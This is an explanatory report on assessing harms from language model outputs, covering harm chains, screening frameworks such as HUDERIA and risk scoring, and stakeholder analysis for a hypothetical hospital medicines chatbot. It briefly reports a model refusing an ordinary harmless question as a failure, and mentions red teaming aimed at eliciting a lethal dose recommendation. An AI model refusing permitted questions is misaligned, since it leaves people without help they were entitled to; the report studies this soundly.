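# Stakeholder and user analysis in assessing the harms of language model outputs

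## How text causes harm, and the steps of an assessment

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, called its output. The output might be a chat reply, a translation, a summary of a letter or a few lines of code. People act on this text when they buy things, travel or take medicines, and sometimes this harms them or others. An assessment of output harms is meant to identify, preferably before a system is released, who might be harmed and how, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be.

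Testing the model alone shows only part of how its text can cause harm. Stakeholder analysis identifies the groups that affect a system or are affected by it, along with their interests, vulnerabilities and influence. User analysis examines who the users are, what they know and need, and how they interpret and act on outputs.

### Failures, harmful outputs and harms

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, point out that writers on this subject use "harm" to mean sometimes a system's behaviour, sometimes the effect of that behaviour on people, and sometimes wider effects on society. Readers of a harm measurement therefore cannot tell which of these it measures.

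A model failure is behaviour that falls short of what the system's makers intended, such as giving a wrong dose, leaking an address or refusing to answer an ordinary question. A harmful output is text that meets a harm criterion, the rule used to classify text as harmful. These criteria vary widely, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that some evaluators count any response short of a refusal as harmful. A harm suffered is a setback to an actual person, such as lost money or a night in hospital. A model that refuses a harmless question has failed, though the refusal may hurt nobody. A model without safeguards that writes a fraudulent email on request has worked as designed, and the email causes no loss until a victim pays.

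*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction using physical analogies. For example, bleach is a hazard, a chemical burn is a harm, and the risk is how probable the burn is and how bad it would be. In this scheme, a language model's behaviour is a hazard. Corvi and colleagues make much the same distinction using speech act theory, a theory of meaning that treats utterances as actions. "Can you pass the salt?" consists of certain words, makes a request, and may lead somebody to pass the salt. Corvi and colleagues class harms with the last of these, as effects of an utterance in the world.

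Whether someone has suffered a harm also depends on what the outcome is compared with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a causal account of harm and a counterfactual one, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Without a medicines chatbot, a patient might call a pharmacist, search the web or guess. A mediocre answer from the chatbot may be worse than the pharmacist's advice but better than a guess. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a mathematical study of how to estimate harm from data, concludes that there is often no single correct notion of harm, and recommends that practitioners choose one with domain experts, ethics reviewers and the people whom the decision affects.

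### From output to consequence

Most harms occur only if a series of events follows the output. Someone reads or hears it (exposure), takes it to mean something (interpretation), and accepts it as the answer to a question without checking elsewhere (reliance). That person then does something, or leaves something undone (action), and someone is worse off as a result (consequence).

A small-claims case from British Columbia documents nearly all of these links. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt read the answer in its ordinary sense and booked two flights at full fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) accepted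 that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers also found the reliance reasonable, since a customer had no way of knowing which part of the website was accurate. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, which is a simple example of the counterfactual comparison. Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the route from text to loss would be the same.

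*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, a behavior, from trust, a state of mind, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. It defines overreliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision that the user ought not to delegate.

Information can also be lost between one link and the next. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 people in the UK work through medical scenarios, most with a chatbot's help. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, who often left out symptoms, the same models named one in roughly 66 to 73% of cases. Participants then included a relevant condition in their own final answer in fewer than 34.5%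 of cases. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw out more of the symptoms. The second drop is harder to attribute to gaps in the models' medical knowledge, because it came after the model had already named a relevant condition, usually alongside wrong ones.

The record is often less complete than Moffatt's screenshot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed three weeks. He had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning, but they never obtained the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters,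 but no specific health warning. The doctors could therefore document the action and the consequence, but nobody can tell whether the output was wrong or the man misread it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* quotes OpenAI's terms of use, which warn users against relying on output as a sole source of truth. Such a warning does not address misreading.

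Some harms have a shorter causal chain. Derczynski and colleagues note that a graphic description of violence can distress a reader who never acts on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts attempted manipulation as a harm in itself, because it works against a person's own deliberation whether or not a bad outcome follows.

### Harmless falsehoods and harmful truths

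A false output may hurt nobody. For example, a novelist might ask for a newspaper story about a poisoning, and the model makes up the drug, the dose and the victim. The story is false, but no one relies on it. Derczynski and colleagues argue that plausible false claims can do harm, but only when someone presents them as true.

Accurate text can also cause harm, and checking facts won't reveal the problem. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that a patient should take two tablets by mouth twice daily. A patient who misreads this as two tablets a day gets half the dose, and if the medicine is an antibiotic, the infection may persist. Patient Care's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports a study in which 70.7% of patients with low literacy could repeat this instruction correctly, but only 34.7% could show how many pills to take in a day.

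*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) instead treats what it calls content harm as "a function of the output alone", so the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. This view is practical because a program can then learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful text and block it. It seems roughly right for leaked passwords. But the tablet instruction would pass any such filter, and should, because most readers need it and the harm comes from misreading it.

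### Users, recipients and affected non-users

A user is someone who writes prompts to the system. A recipient is anyone who reads or hears an output, whether or not they asked for it. An affected non-user is someone who never uses the system but is harmed by or benefits from an output. These groups overlap. Most users are also recipients, and a non-user who is harmed by acting on an answer a friend forwarded is both a recipient and an affected non-user.

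Text can harm someone who never read it. *Language Barrier* (Flores, 2006) describes a 10-month-old girl with anaemia whose parents spoke only Spanish. The prescription was for 1.2 ml of an iron solution daily, and the pharmacy's label was in English. The pharmacist demonstrated the dose with a dropper and the parents nodded. At home they gave her a household tablespoon, about 15 ml, or 12.5 times the dose. She vomited, spent a night in hospital and recovered. This case did not involve a language model, but a chatbot's correct answer could cause harm in the same way, with the parents as recipients and the infant as an affected non-user. Even a single word can lead to a dosing error. Gaunt (2007) reports that a Spanish-speaking mother applied a cream to her baby's rash up to 11 times a day after following a label in mixed English and Spanish, in which "once" could be read as the Spanish word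 for eleven.

Derczynski and colleagues also include people whom a study of users would leave out. Publishers who share a model's text may be legally liable for it. People described in the text have no say in it and may never learn that it exists.

### Allocative and representational harm

Allocative harm is a loss of resources or opportunities, such as a job, a loan or Moffatt's refund. Representational harm comes from text that demeans or stereotypes a social group, or treats it as though it did not exist. Bodily injury fits neither definition neatly, and Derczynski and colleagues draw on one taxonomy that lists diminished health under interpersonal harms.

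Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, use a loan example to distinguish allocative from representational harm. An algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still finds them suitable for the loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but a mistaken label may lead them to think worse of themselves, which an auditor would miss by counting approved loans.

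Much of the difficulty in measuring these harms is that they affect beliefs and feelings. Psychologists have questionnaires for self-esteem and social anxiety, but a survey after every conversation would annoy users, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. The effects can also be tiny for each person but large for a group, as when many people become slightly less likely to apply for a certain kind of job. Corvi and colleagues stress a further problem with erasure, which is that it often consists of a lack of representation. An assessor can search outputs for a slur, but to find that a group is missing, they must already know which group to look for.

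These two papers also disagree about where the harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues hold that text reproducing a harmful social hierarchy entrenches that hierarchy as soon as it is output. Chien and Danks look for harm in changes to people's thoughts and emotions. An assessor who takes the first view can learn a good deal from classifying outputs, while one who takes the second needs to do research with people. Even Corvi and colleagues accept that some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, do not show up in outputs, and that assessors would probably have to study behaviour over time to find them.

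### The steps of an assessment

A screen is a short first assessment used to decide whether a system needs a detailed one and, if so, what it must cover. It saves effort on systems that can do little damage.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. For example, a red team might try to get a medicines chatbot to recommend a lethal dose. Success would prove that the output is possible, but not that any patient would see or believe it.

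An impact assessment estimates how a system will affect people. In its full form, called a detailed impact analysis, assessors judge the severity and probability of each harm for each affected group. Severity includes how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, and whether it can be reversed.

| Step | What the assessors do | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
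| Screen | Decide whether the system needs a detailed assessment | The uses, groups and possible harms to examine |
| Stakeholder and user analysis | Identify users, recipients and affected non-users, and find out what they know, need and do | A list of groups with their vulnerabilities and likely routes to harm |
| Harm statements | Write testable sentences, each naming an output, the person harmed, the route and the consequence | Targets for the red team and questions for tests with people |
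| Red teaming | Try to produce the outputs in the statements, and rate the results against a harm criterion | Example outputs and the share of attempts that succeeded |
| Tests with people | Show outputs to members of the groups and record what they understand and do | Rates of misunderstanding, reliance and wrong action |
| Detailed impact analysis | Combine the evidence on severity and probability for each group | A decision to release, change or withhold the system |

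The order of the steps can change. If a red team finds an output nobody foresaw, the assessors go back and write a new harm statement. Some procedures also leave out steps. Derczynski and colleagues propose one in which assessors define the context, select the relevant risks, choose who will do the work, probe the model by hand and write a report, with no separate step in which readers show what they have understood. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats model behaviour as something evaluators can reliably capture in advance, which is a reason to concentrate on the model before release.

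### A hospital group's chatbot

A hypothetical hospital group runs a chatbot that answers discharged patients' questions about their medicines. It handles 40,000 conversations a month, 4,000 of them with people who read the service's language poorly. Family carers also act on its answers.

Real services of this kind exist. EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* describes two Canadian networks that introduced such tools in October 2026, one of them for cardiac, surgical and maternity patients. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes a chatbot inside a patient portal in the United States. The volume in the invented example is modest compared with that of a retailer's health chatbot, which received more than 100,000 questions in its first week (The Canadian Press, *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more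 people turn to AI*, 2026).

Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks a chatbot about a missed tablet, and it correctly tells him not to double the next dose. A reader who misses the word "not" may take two tablets and bleed. If the patient's daughter types the question and fills his pillbox, she is the user and he is an affected non-user. If he types it and shows her the screen, she is a recipient and does not appear in the hospital's logs. The figure of 40,000 counts conversations, so it may include one anxious patient ten times and leave out a carer who reads over his shoulder.

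## Screening a system to decide how much assessment it needs

A detailed impact analysis takes time and money, and an organisation with hundreds of AI systems cannot carry one out for each. Screening clears some systems and refers the others for further work. The screening team usually has only documents and its own knowledge to go on, since nobody has yet tested the model for harmful answers or watched a user read one. Much of the screening is therefore informed guesswork, and a wrong guess can clear a dangerous system without further assessment.

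### The Council of Europe's risk analysis

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, publishes HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its first part, Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), serves as a screen. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides COBRA into four steps: scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage.

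During scoping, the team records what the system is for, where it will operate, what data it uses and how far humans intervene. It also makes a first list of the people the system may affect and notes who is responsible for what. A business case and some desk research may be enough for this. The Council of Europe recommends a team with both technical and non-technical members.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are features of a system or its surroundings that are associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. They may come from the application (the sector and its laws), design and development (the data and the model) or deployment (staff training and safeguards). A medicines chatbot could easily have all three kinds. It is used in healthcare, its language model's answers are hard to predict, and there may be no pharmacist to check an answer before the patient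 reads it.

In the mapping step, the team makes a first estimate of the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm to each affected group. It also records benefits, because a system can distribute them unfairly. COBRA has no fixed formula for combining the estimates. A team may use numbers, a risk matrix or written rules, but the Council of Europe suggests that the method account for both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. An average over all users would hide a grave harm to a few, such as one fatal bleed among 40,000 patients who are otherwise pleased with the service.

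According to the Council of Europe, the assessment can stop after triage if the system probably won't affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or if the team decides not to build it because its use would be incompatible with human rights. Serious potential impacts may justify more work, including stakeholder engagement and a full risk and impact assessment.

The triage guidance also allows a team to stop if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely", which is risky for systems that produce text. Read literally, this wording lets a team drop a fatal harm because it seems improbable, before anyone has measured the probability. A safer rule would require that a harm be both unlikely and minor, or that the team have evidence that a grave harm is rare.

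### Whether to build the system at all

Triage also includes what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", which help a team judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. There are six:

- Does AI suit the problem, or would existing tools and processes solve it better?
- How far will the system meet the needs of the organisation deploying it?
- Will its effects be fair across the affected groups?
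- Are the data good enough, and representative enough, for it to work safely?
- Does the organisation have the staff and money to control the risks?
- How might people misuse the system, or use it for something other than its intended purpose?

The comparison with existing processes covers marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what is already there. This is close to the counterfactual account of harm. A hospital that already has a pharmacist available by phone day and night should compare its chatbot with that service, while a chatbot for patients who would otherwise search the web has a much lower standard to meet.

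The zero questions come in COBRA's last step, and the team can return to them when it plans how to reduce the risks. By then it may have signed a contract with a supplier and promised the service to patients, which makes it awkward to decide against building the system. The Council of Europe allows users to change the order of HUDERIA's main parts, and a team could sensibly discuss the alternatives to AI first.

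### What the 2026 resources add

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) described COBRA's steps but did not include the supporting lists. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025), the drafters had decided to adopt the main document and postpone the detailed material to 2025. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved that material in February 2026.

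It consists of five lists. Resources A, B and C contain questions about risk factors in the application, in design and development, and in deployment, with explanations and many examples. Resource E describes 17 areas of concern, among them privacy, health, children and democracy. Resource F matches sectors, such as healthcare or policing, with the areas most likely to matter there. The drafting committee considered a Resource D but did not include it.

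The questions make the steps easier to carry out. For example, a team estimating how many people a system could affect can compare that system with four samples. The "large" one is a health insurer's tool covering about 1.2 million people. The "small" one is a chatbot that a local charity with 60 employees uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about their rights and about shelters. The chatbot also shows why a team shouldn't screen by size alone, since a wrong answer about a shelter could put a survivor in danger.

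Several entries apply directly to language models. Resource B lists large language models among techniques that are hard to predict, verify or explain, and Resource C warns that human oversight can become illusory when staff rely too much on a system's output. Other questions cover whether children are likely to use the system or be affected by it, and how close its output comes to a decision or an action.

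However, a team that relied only on the sector list could miss much of what can go wrong with a medicines chatbot. Resource F links healthcare to areas including physical and mental integrity, privacy, non-discrimination, health and children. It does not link healthcare to "opinions, expression and information", the area where Resource E mentions inaccurate information. The health entry in Resource E covers biased data, privacy and over-reliance on AI for diagnoses, but not the risk that a patient misreads a correct answer. The Council of Europe describes the lists as illustrative, not as best practice or minimum standards. Reading all 17 areas would take a team perhaps an hour, which seems worthwhile for a system that the public will use.

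### The Risk Index Number

HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, that came closer to a numerical score than HUDERIA does. The proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), includes a two-part form. The first part has 71 questions about the system and its context. Some answers indicate a prohibitive risk factor, which calls for action to prevent the harm before the project goes ahead. Others indicate major or moderate risk factors, which the team can reduce to a tolerable level.

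The second part has 40 statements about possible harms, such as discrimination or loss of life. For each one the team chooses a likelihood: unlikely (1), possible (2), likely (3) or very likely (4). It enters 0 only if it can say with certainty that the harm does not apply. Every harm with a likelihood of at least 1 then receives a Risk Index Number. In the example that Leslie and colleagues give, the components add up as follows:

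severity = gravity + people affected

Risk Index Number = severity + likelihood

Gravity is a score for how serious the harm could be. The score for people affected stands for a range, so a 1 does not mean one person. Three rows from the example show how the totals convert to risk levels.

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Severity | Likelihood | Risk Index Number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
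| Exposure to humiliation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| Mistaking the computer for a person | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
| Loss of life or of physical or psychological integrity | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | High |

The number helps put a long list of harms in rough order. But Leslie and colleagues note that the scores for gravity and people affected are ordinal, which means they give a ranking but not the distance between ranks. A gravity of 4 is worse than a gravity of 3, but it might be twice or a thousand times as bad. Adding such scores has odd results. If the team changed the likelihood of the last harm from "possible" to "unlikely", its total would fall to 6, and an unlikely death would rank level with possible confusion about whether one is talking to a machine.

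Adding likelihood and severity points is defensible if each extra point multiplies the probability or severity of a harm by a fixed amount. If every point of likelihood made a harm ten times as probable, and every point of severity made it ten times as bad, adding the points would amount to multiplying probability by severity, which is how one calculates an expected loss. The form's likelihood levels do not rise by a fixed factor. "Unlikely" covers everything from low to highly improbable, so a harm that follows one conversation in 100 could get the same score as one that follows one in a million. At 40,000 conversations a month, the first harm would happen 400 times a month and the second about once in two years.

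### From a short survey to a human decision

Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, describe a complete process that starts with a coarse screen and ends with a decision. Their version is a simple demonstration built for use in Brazil.

A developer first completes a brief pre-assessment that determines which of four longer surveys to fill in. These cover privacy and data protection, children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights. If the system uses personal data, for example, the privacy survey is compulsory. Corrêa and colleagues chose these subjects because Brazil already had plenty of law on them, even though it had no law specifically on AI.

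Each answer can raise a system's impact score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score counts towards particular ethical principles, so the privacy survey yields results for privacy, transparency and accountability. Dividing each result by the highest possible score puts the results on a common scale. A system that scored 6 out of a possible 15 points on privacy would have a standardised score of 0.4.

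Every developer also completes a survey called the Ethical Troubleshoot, which includes some open-ended questions. It covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its audience, and how the developer has considered users' needs. For a medicines chatbot, this survey might well be the most informative, because none of the four scored surveys deals specifically with health.

The results go to a board of human evaluators, preferably from many disciplines and from outside the organisation that built the system. The board assigns a low, intermediate or high impact level for each of the six principles of fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. The developer then receives recommendations for each level, which explain why the principle matters, what to do and which tools can help. Corrêa and colleagues insist on a human decision because they do not think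 a machine should settle ethical questions about people.

Corrêa and colleagues have doubts about their own scores. The scale is cardinal, so it treats the distances between numbers as meaningful. It is far from obvious how to translate a legal duty into such a number, or how to decide, for example, whether failing to ask for consent is exactly as bad as failing to explain a decision or half as bad. Any single answer can raise or lower a principle's score by at most 1 point, and about a fifth of the total scoring lowers the impact. Corrêa and colleagues gave more weight to raising the score because they were mainly looking for failures, but the proportion is still a choice. They convert the results into three levels to make them easier to understand, and suggest that others may find a better way. The levels hide the scores' false precision, but a poorly chosen weight can still move a system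 from one level to another.

They also worry about the board, because its judgement is subjective and may be biased. Without good evaluators, they warn, the service could become "Ethics Washing as a Service". They published the framework before fully implementing and testing it, so it is unknown how often it would overlook a harmful system.

Canada's federal government relies more on arithmetic. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. Questions about risk produce a raw score, and questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score determines which of four levels the system is assigned, and a government directive sets requirements for each level, such as outside review or human involvement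 in the decision. A system with a raw score of 55% would be on the third level, but the deduction would move it to the second.

A fixed rule like this is predictable, and departments cannot easily avoid it by arguing for an exception. The board in Brazil has more freedom to notice something the questionnaire left out. The Canadian tool is also a poor fit for many language model outputs, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to take a tablet, because they involve no administrative decision about anyone.

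### How many harmful systems a screen misses

Suppose an organisation has 200 systems, of which 20 are seriously harmful. Its screen has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it refers 80% of the harmful systems for detailed analysis, and a specificity of 75%, meaning it clears 75% of the others.

| | Seriously harmful | Not seriously harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| Cleared | 4 | 135 | 139 |
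| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The screen saves the organisation 139 detailed analyses, but four harmful systems go into use without one. Only 16 of the 61 systems referred (about 26%) are seriously harmful, and the rest are false alarms. A high share of false alarms is normal when harmful systems are rare, and it doesn't mean the screen is broken.

If the detailed analysis catches 90% of the 16 harmful systems it receives, it will find 14.4 on average. The whole process therefore catches 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the harmful systems, and the organisation would be wrong to quote 90% as the overall rate. Even a perfect analysis could not raise that rate above 80%, because it would never receive the four harmful systems that the screen cleared.

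The organisation could make its screen more cautious. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 95% and lowers specificity to 50%. The screen now refers 109 systems and misses only one harmful one, and the whole process catches about 86% of harmful systems. This requires 48 more analyses to catch, on average, 2.7 more harmful systems, or about 18 analyses for each. The extra work is much easier to justify if the harm is a death than if it is a mildly annoying email. The calculation assumes that the detailed analysis still catches 90% of the harmful systems referred to it. It may catch fewer, because the harmful systems that the original screen missed are likely to be less obvious.

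In practice nobody knows the sensitivity in advance. To estimate it, the organisation has to analyse some of the systems that its screen cleared. If it picks 20 of the 139 cleared systems at random, there is a 53% chance that the sample contains none of the four harmful ones, so finding nothing wrong in those 20 is weak evidence that the screen works.

### Screens that developers fill in themselves

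Developers know the data, the model and its faults better than anyone, so a screen would be hard to complete without them. They also have an interest in the result, because a low score saves them work and may bring the launch forward. Leslie and colleagues designed their form for project teams to complete. The Council of Europe leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team.

Corrêa and colleagues object that a guidebook by Google researchers leaves the people who use it to judge their own success, and they want an outside party to do the judging. Yet in their own hypothetical case, the company building the product answers the surveys on which the board bases its decision. An outside board can spot an implausible answer, but it will have trouble noticing a group of people the developer never mentioned.

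A developer can honestly leave out some of the people a system affects. For example, a developer who has to state how many people a medicines chatbot affects may give an accurate count of registered accounts. That count would leave out a father whose daughter types the question for him and fills his pillbox.

Dividing the work can limit the problem. The developer supplies facts, such as which model the system uses and what records it can read, and someone outside the project estimates the probability and severity of harm. For a medicines chatbot, this could be a pharmacist who takes calls from confused patients. An outsider should also check every harm that the developer has marked as not applicable, because a 0 on the Turing Institute's form removes that harm from the calculation. If nobody knows the answer to an important question, the team should refer the system, because counting "don't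 know" as "no" would let teams avoid further assessment by not finding out.

### General-purpose models

COBRA's scoping step starts with a system's purpose and the places where people will use it. This is hard to do for a general-purpose model, which can write a novel, draft a contract or answer a question about blood thinners. Its supplier cannot list every use, and a screen based on a few typical ones will miss harms that arise from the others. For example, the man who replaced his table salt with bromide had used a general chatbot, and a team screening that product for "help with writing and research" would probably not have considered a case like his.

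The 2026 resources include questions about misuse and repurposing. One example is a face recognition system meant to confirm people's identity, which its operators then use to look for petty criminals at a concert. The Council of Europe says an assessment should be updated or repeated when a system's function changes in this way. However, users of a general-purpose model change its function every day without telling anyone.

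It makes more sense to screen each deployment than to screen the model once, because the same model might pass as a tool for summarising minutes but need a full assessment as a source of medical advice. The hospital group can screen its own chatbot because it knows its patients, its medicines and its telephone line. The supplier could not complete that screen, but it can contribute what it knows about the model, such as how often the model invents a dose or how well it handles other languages.

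The public decides what to use an open-ended assistant for, so nobody can rule out serious uses in advance. The cautious course is to refer the product for assessment without screening it first. The supplier can also release it to a limited group and study what people use it for. COBRA's resources mention phased release as a way to find and manage harms before a wider launch. Phased release works less well for rare uses, which may not turn up among a few thousand early users.

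### When to screen again

A screen describes a system at one moment. In its HUDERIA methodology, the Council of Europe recommends planning reassessments until the system is retired, with more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly. Reasons for a review include security flaws, harmful incidents, new laws, shifts in how people behave, and changes to the data, the model or its connections to other systems. HUDERIA sets no thresholds, so each organisation must choose its own.

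Some changes are easy to miss because they happen outside the organisation. A supplier may replace the model behind a chatbot without any change to the web page. The new model may be more accurate on average but write longer answers, which some patients will find harder to follow. A change in users matters just as much. If a hospital starts giving the chatbot's address to the parents of sick children, the system has new recipients and new patients even though its software is the same.

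It helps to write the triggers down when the first screen is complete. The hospital group might screen again whenever:

- the supplier changes the model, or the hospital changes the instructions that the model receives;
- the chatbot gains a new language or access to patients' records;
- another group, such as children's wards, begins to use it;
- the share of conversations with people who read the language poorly rises from 10% to 15%;
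- a patient comes to serious harm after acting on an answer, or staff report a near miss.

Screening the system again on a set date, say once a year, is also useful because some changes will set off none of these triggers. A new screen need not repeat everything. For example, if only the language has changed, the team can keep its description of the medicines and look again at who will read the answers.

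### Screening the hospital's chatbot

If no pharmacist reads the hospital chatbot's answers before patients do, scoping already identifies several risk factors: a healthcare setting, a language model, little human oversight, and users who may be ill, tired or old. A tenth of the chatbot's 40,000 monthly conversations are with people who read the language poorly, and some patients whose carers act on the answers may be children.

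One case for the impact mapping is the patient on a blood thinner who misreads "do not double the next dose". The scale of the harm is high because a serious bleed can kill. Its reversibility is low because a patient may never fully recover from bleeding in the brain. The scope is uncertain because the hospital doesn't know how many of the conversations concern blood thinners or how many people take part in them.

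The probability is also uncertain, and a scoring system can make it look more certain than it is. If the harm scores 4 for gravity and 1 for people affected, as in the Turing Institute's example, rating it "possible" gives a Risk Index Number of 7 and a high level, while rating it "unlikely" gives 6 and a moderate level. Yet "unlikely" could mean one conversation in 10,000, which at this volume would be four a month. The team has no evidence for choosing one rating over the other, so it should not let that choice decide how much assessment the chatbot gets.

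The zero questions don't rule the chatbot out. Many patients have questions at night, when a telephone line may be closed, and a quick, correct answer could prevent some errors. But the hospital doesn't yet know whether the benefits reach people who read poorly, or whether the chatbot does better than the hospital's existing leaflet and telephone line. It also needs to check whether it has enough pharmacists to review conversations and follow up on dangerous ones.

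The screen therefore refers the chatbot for a detailed assessment. The team passes the following to the people who will carry out the stakeholder and user analysis:

| What passes on | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | Questions about missed doses, how much to take and when, side effects, and combining medicines |
| Other likely uses | Emergencies, new symptoms, and questions about another person's medicines |
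| Groups to examine | Patients who type questions, people who read the language poorly, family carers, and patients (including children) whose medicines someone else manages |
| Possible harms | Taking a double dose or half a dose, stopping a medicine, delaying a call for help, and exposure of private health details |
| Unknowns | The number of people behind the 40,000 conversations, how many of them are carers, how often readers misunderstand correct answers, and what patients would do without the chatbot |

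## Identifying who uses, receives or is affected by the outputs

A screening team lists the affected groups at a desk, so the list includes only the people its members thought of. In stakeholder analysis, assessors extend that list and decide who on it most needs attention. User analysis takes longer because assessors have to find out how these people read and use the outputs.

### Bender's typology

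Bender (2024), in *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, classifies the people whom language technology affects, using a typology she published with Alexandra D'Arcy in 2023. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology themselves, by choice or because they have to. Indirect stakeholders are affected when someone else uses it. The typology also covers people who help make the technology, knowingly or not.

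| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct, by choice | Someone who relies on automatic captions that give no sign of how accurate they are |
| Direct, not by choice | A job applicant who has to talk to a virtual interviewer, or a reader who mistakes generated text for a person's own statement |
| Indirect, harm to an individual | Someone whom the police arrested after a translation program got their words wrong |
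| Indirect, harm to a community | Speakers of a dialect that a program cannot analyse, so that officials who use it to gauge public opinion miss their views |
| Development | Workers who label disturbing text (direct), and people whose writing ends up in the training data without their knowledge (indirect) |

The slides for *Societal Impact of NLP*, a University of Washington class on natural language processing, include another type of stakeholder, the subject of a query. This is someone whom a user looks up or whose words a user enters into a system, like the person whom the police arrested. Chatbot queries can have subjects too. A patient who asks a hospital's chatbot whether his neighbour Anna can drink while she is on lithium discloses her illness to the hospital and perhaps to the company that supplies the model.

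Bender's direct stakeholders include users and recipients, and most of her indirect stakeholders are affected non-users. The division by choice also covers whether a person can go elsewhere, which those three terms leave out. If the hospital closes its telephone line at night, a patient with a question at 3 a.m. is no longer using the chatbot by choice, although the chatbot has not changed. The development row matters less here, since an answer about tablets does not cause an annotator's low pay. One exception is a person whose private details were in the training data and later appear in an output.

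Researchers often identify stakeholders loosely. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) surveyed 20 papers from 2025 and concluded that this literature fails to identify accurately whom the bias affects, directly or indirectly. Many of the papers do name stakeholders, but the groups can be enormous. By Bhandari's account, the stakeholders of a test suite for Southeast Asian languages are the region's 700 million speakers, whom a wrong answer could affect in very different ways. A paper on medical models is more useful to an assessor because it names African clinicians and communities, who may be worse off when a model recommends Western treatments by default and omits traditional ones.

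### Value sensitive design

Bender bases the typology partly on value sensitive design, an approach associated with the information scientist Batya Friedman. Designers identify the stakeholders and what they value, then design the technology to support those values. Identifying values can expose conflicts that a list of groups would not. For example, a daughter who fills her father's pillbox may want the chatbot to know all his medicines, while he may not want her to know about his antidepressant. The designers could let him choose which medicines she can ask about.

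One technique from this approach is the value scenario, a story about what happens once a technology has been in wide use for years. Unlike an ordinary design scenario, which follows a user and typically ends well, it also follows other people and explores what could go wrong. In one for the hospital, set five years from now, most patients use the chatbot and managers have cut the telephone line to two hours a day. The people who still ring are those who cannot read the chatbot's answers, so a survey of today's users would not find them.

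Some of the university's students complained that the published scenarios were too gloomy. Even an improbable scenario can include a group that the team forgot, so the gloominess matters little when the aim is to find missing groups. It would be a problem if the team used the scenarios to judge how likely the harm is.

### The Council of Europe's five steps

The second part of HUDERIA is a five-step process for involving stakeholders. The Council of Europe treats it as optional, though the risks found in the screen should inform how much affected people take part.

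For stakeholder analysis, the Council of Europe recommends considering the views of people who are at disproportionate risk from the system, especially vulnerable to the harm, or have little ability to influence the system. A patient who reads poorly and has just come home with five new medicines may belong to all three groups.

Next, the assessors consider how their own backgrounds affect what they notice. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, has team members consider their age, first language, disabilities, education, income and place in the organisation's hierarchy. Suppose the hospital's team consists of two pharmacists, an engineer and a manager. All four have degrees, and none has ever had to work out a dose from a label in a second language. Team members can easily describe themselves and then carry on as before. The exercise is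 more useful if they also answer Leslie and colleagues' question about which missing viewpoints would strengthen the assessment, and then recruit someone who has them.

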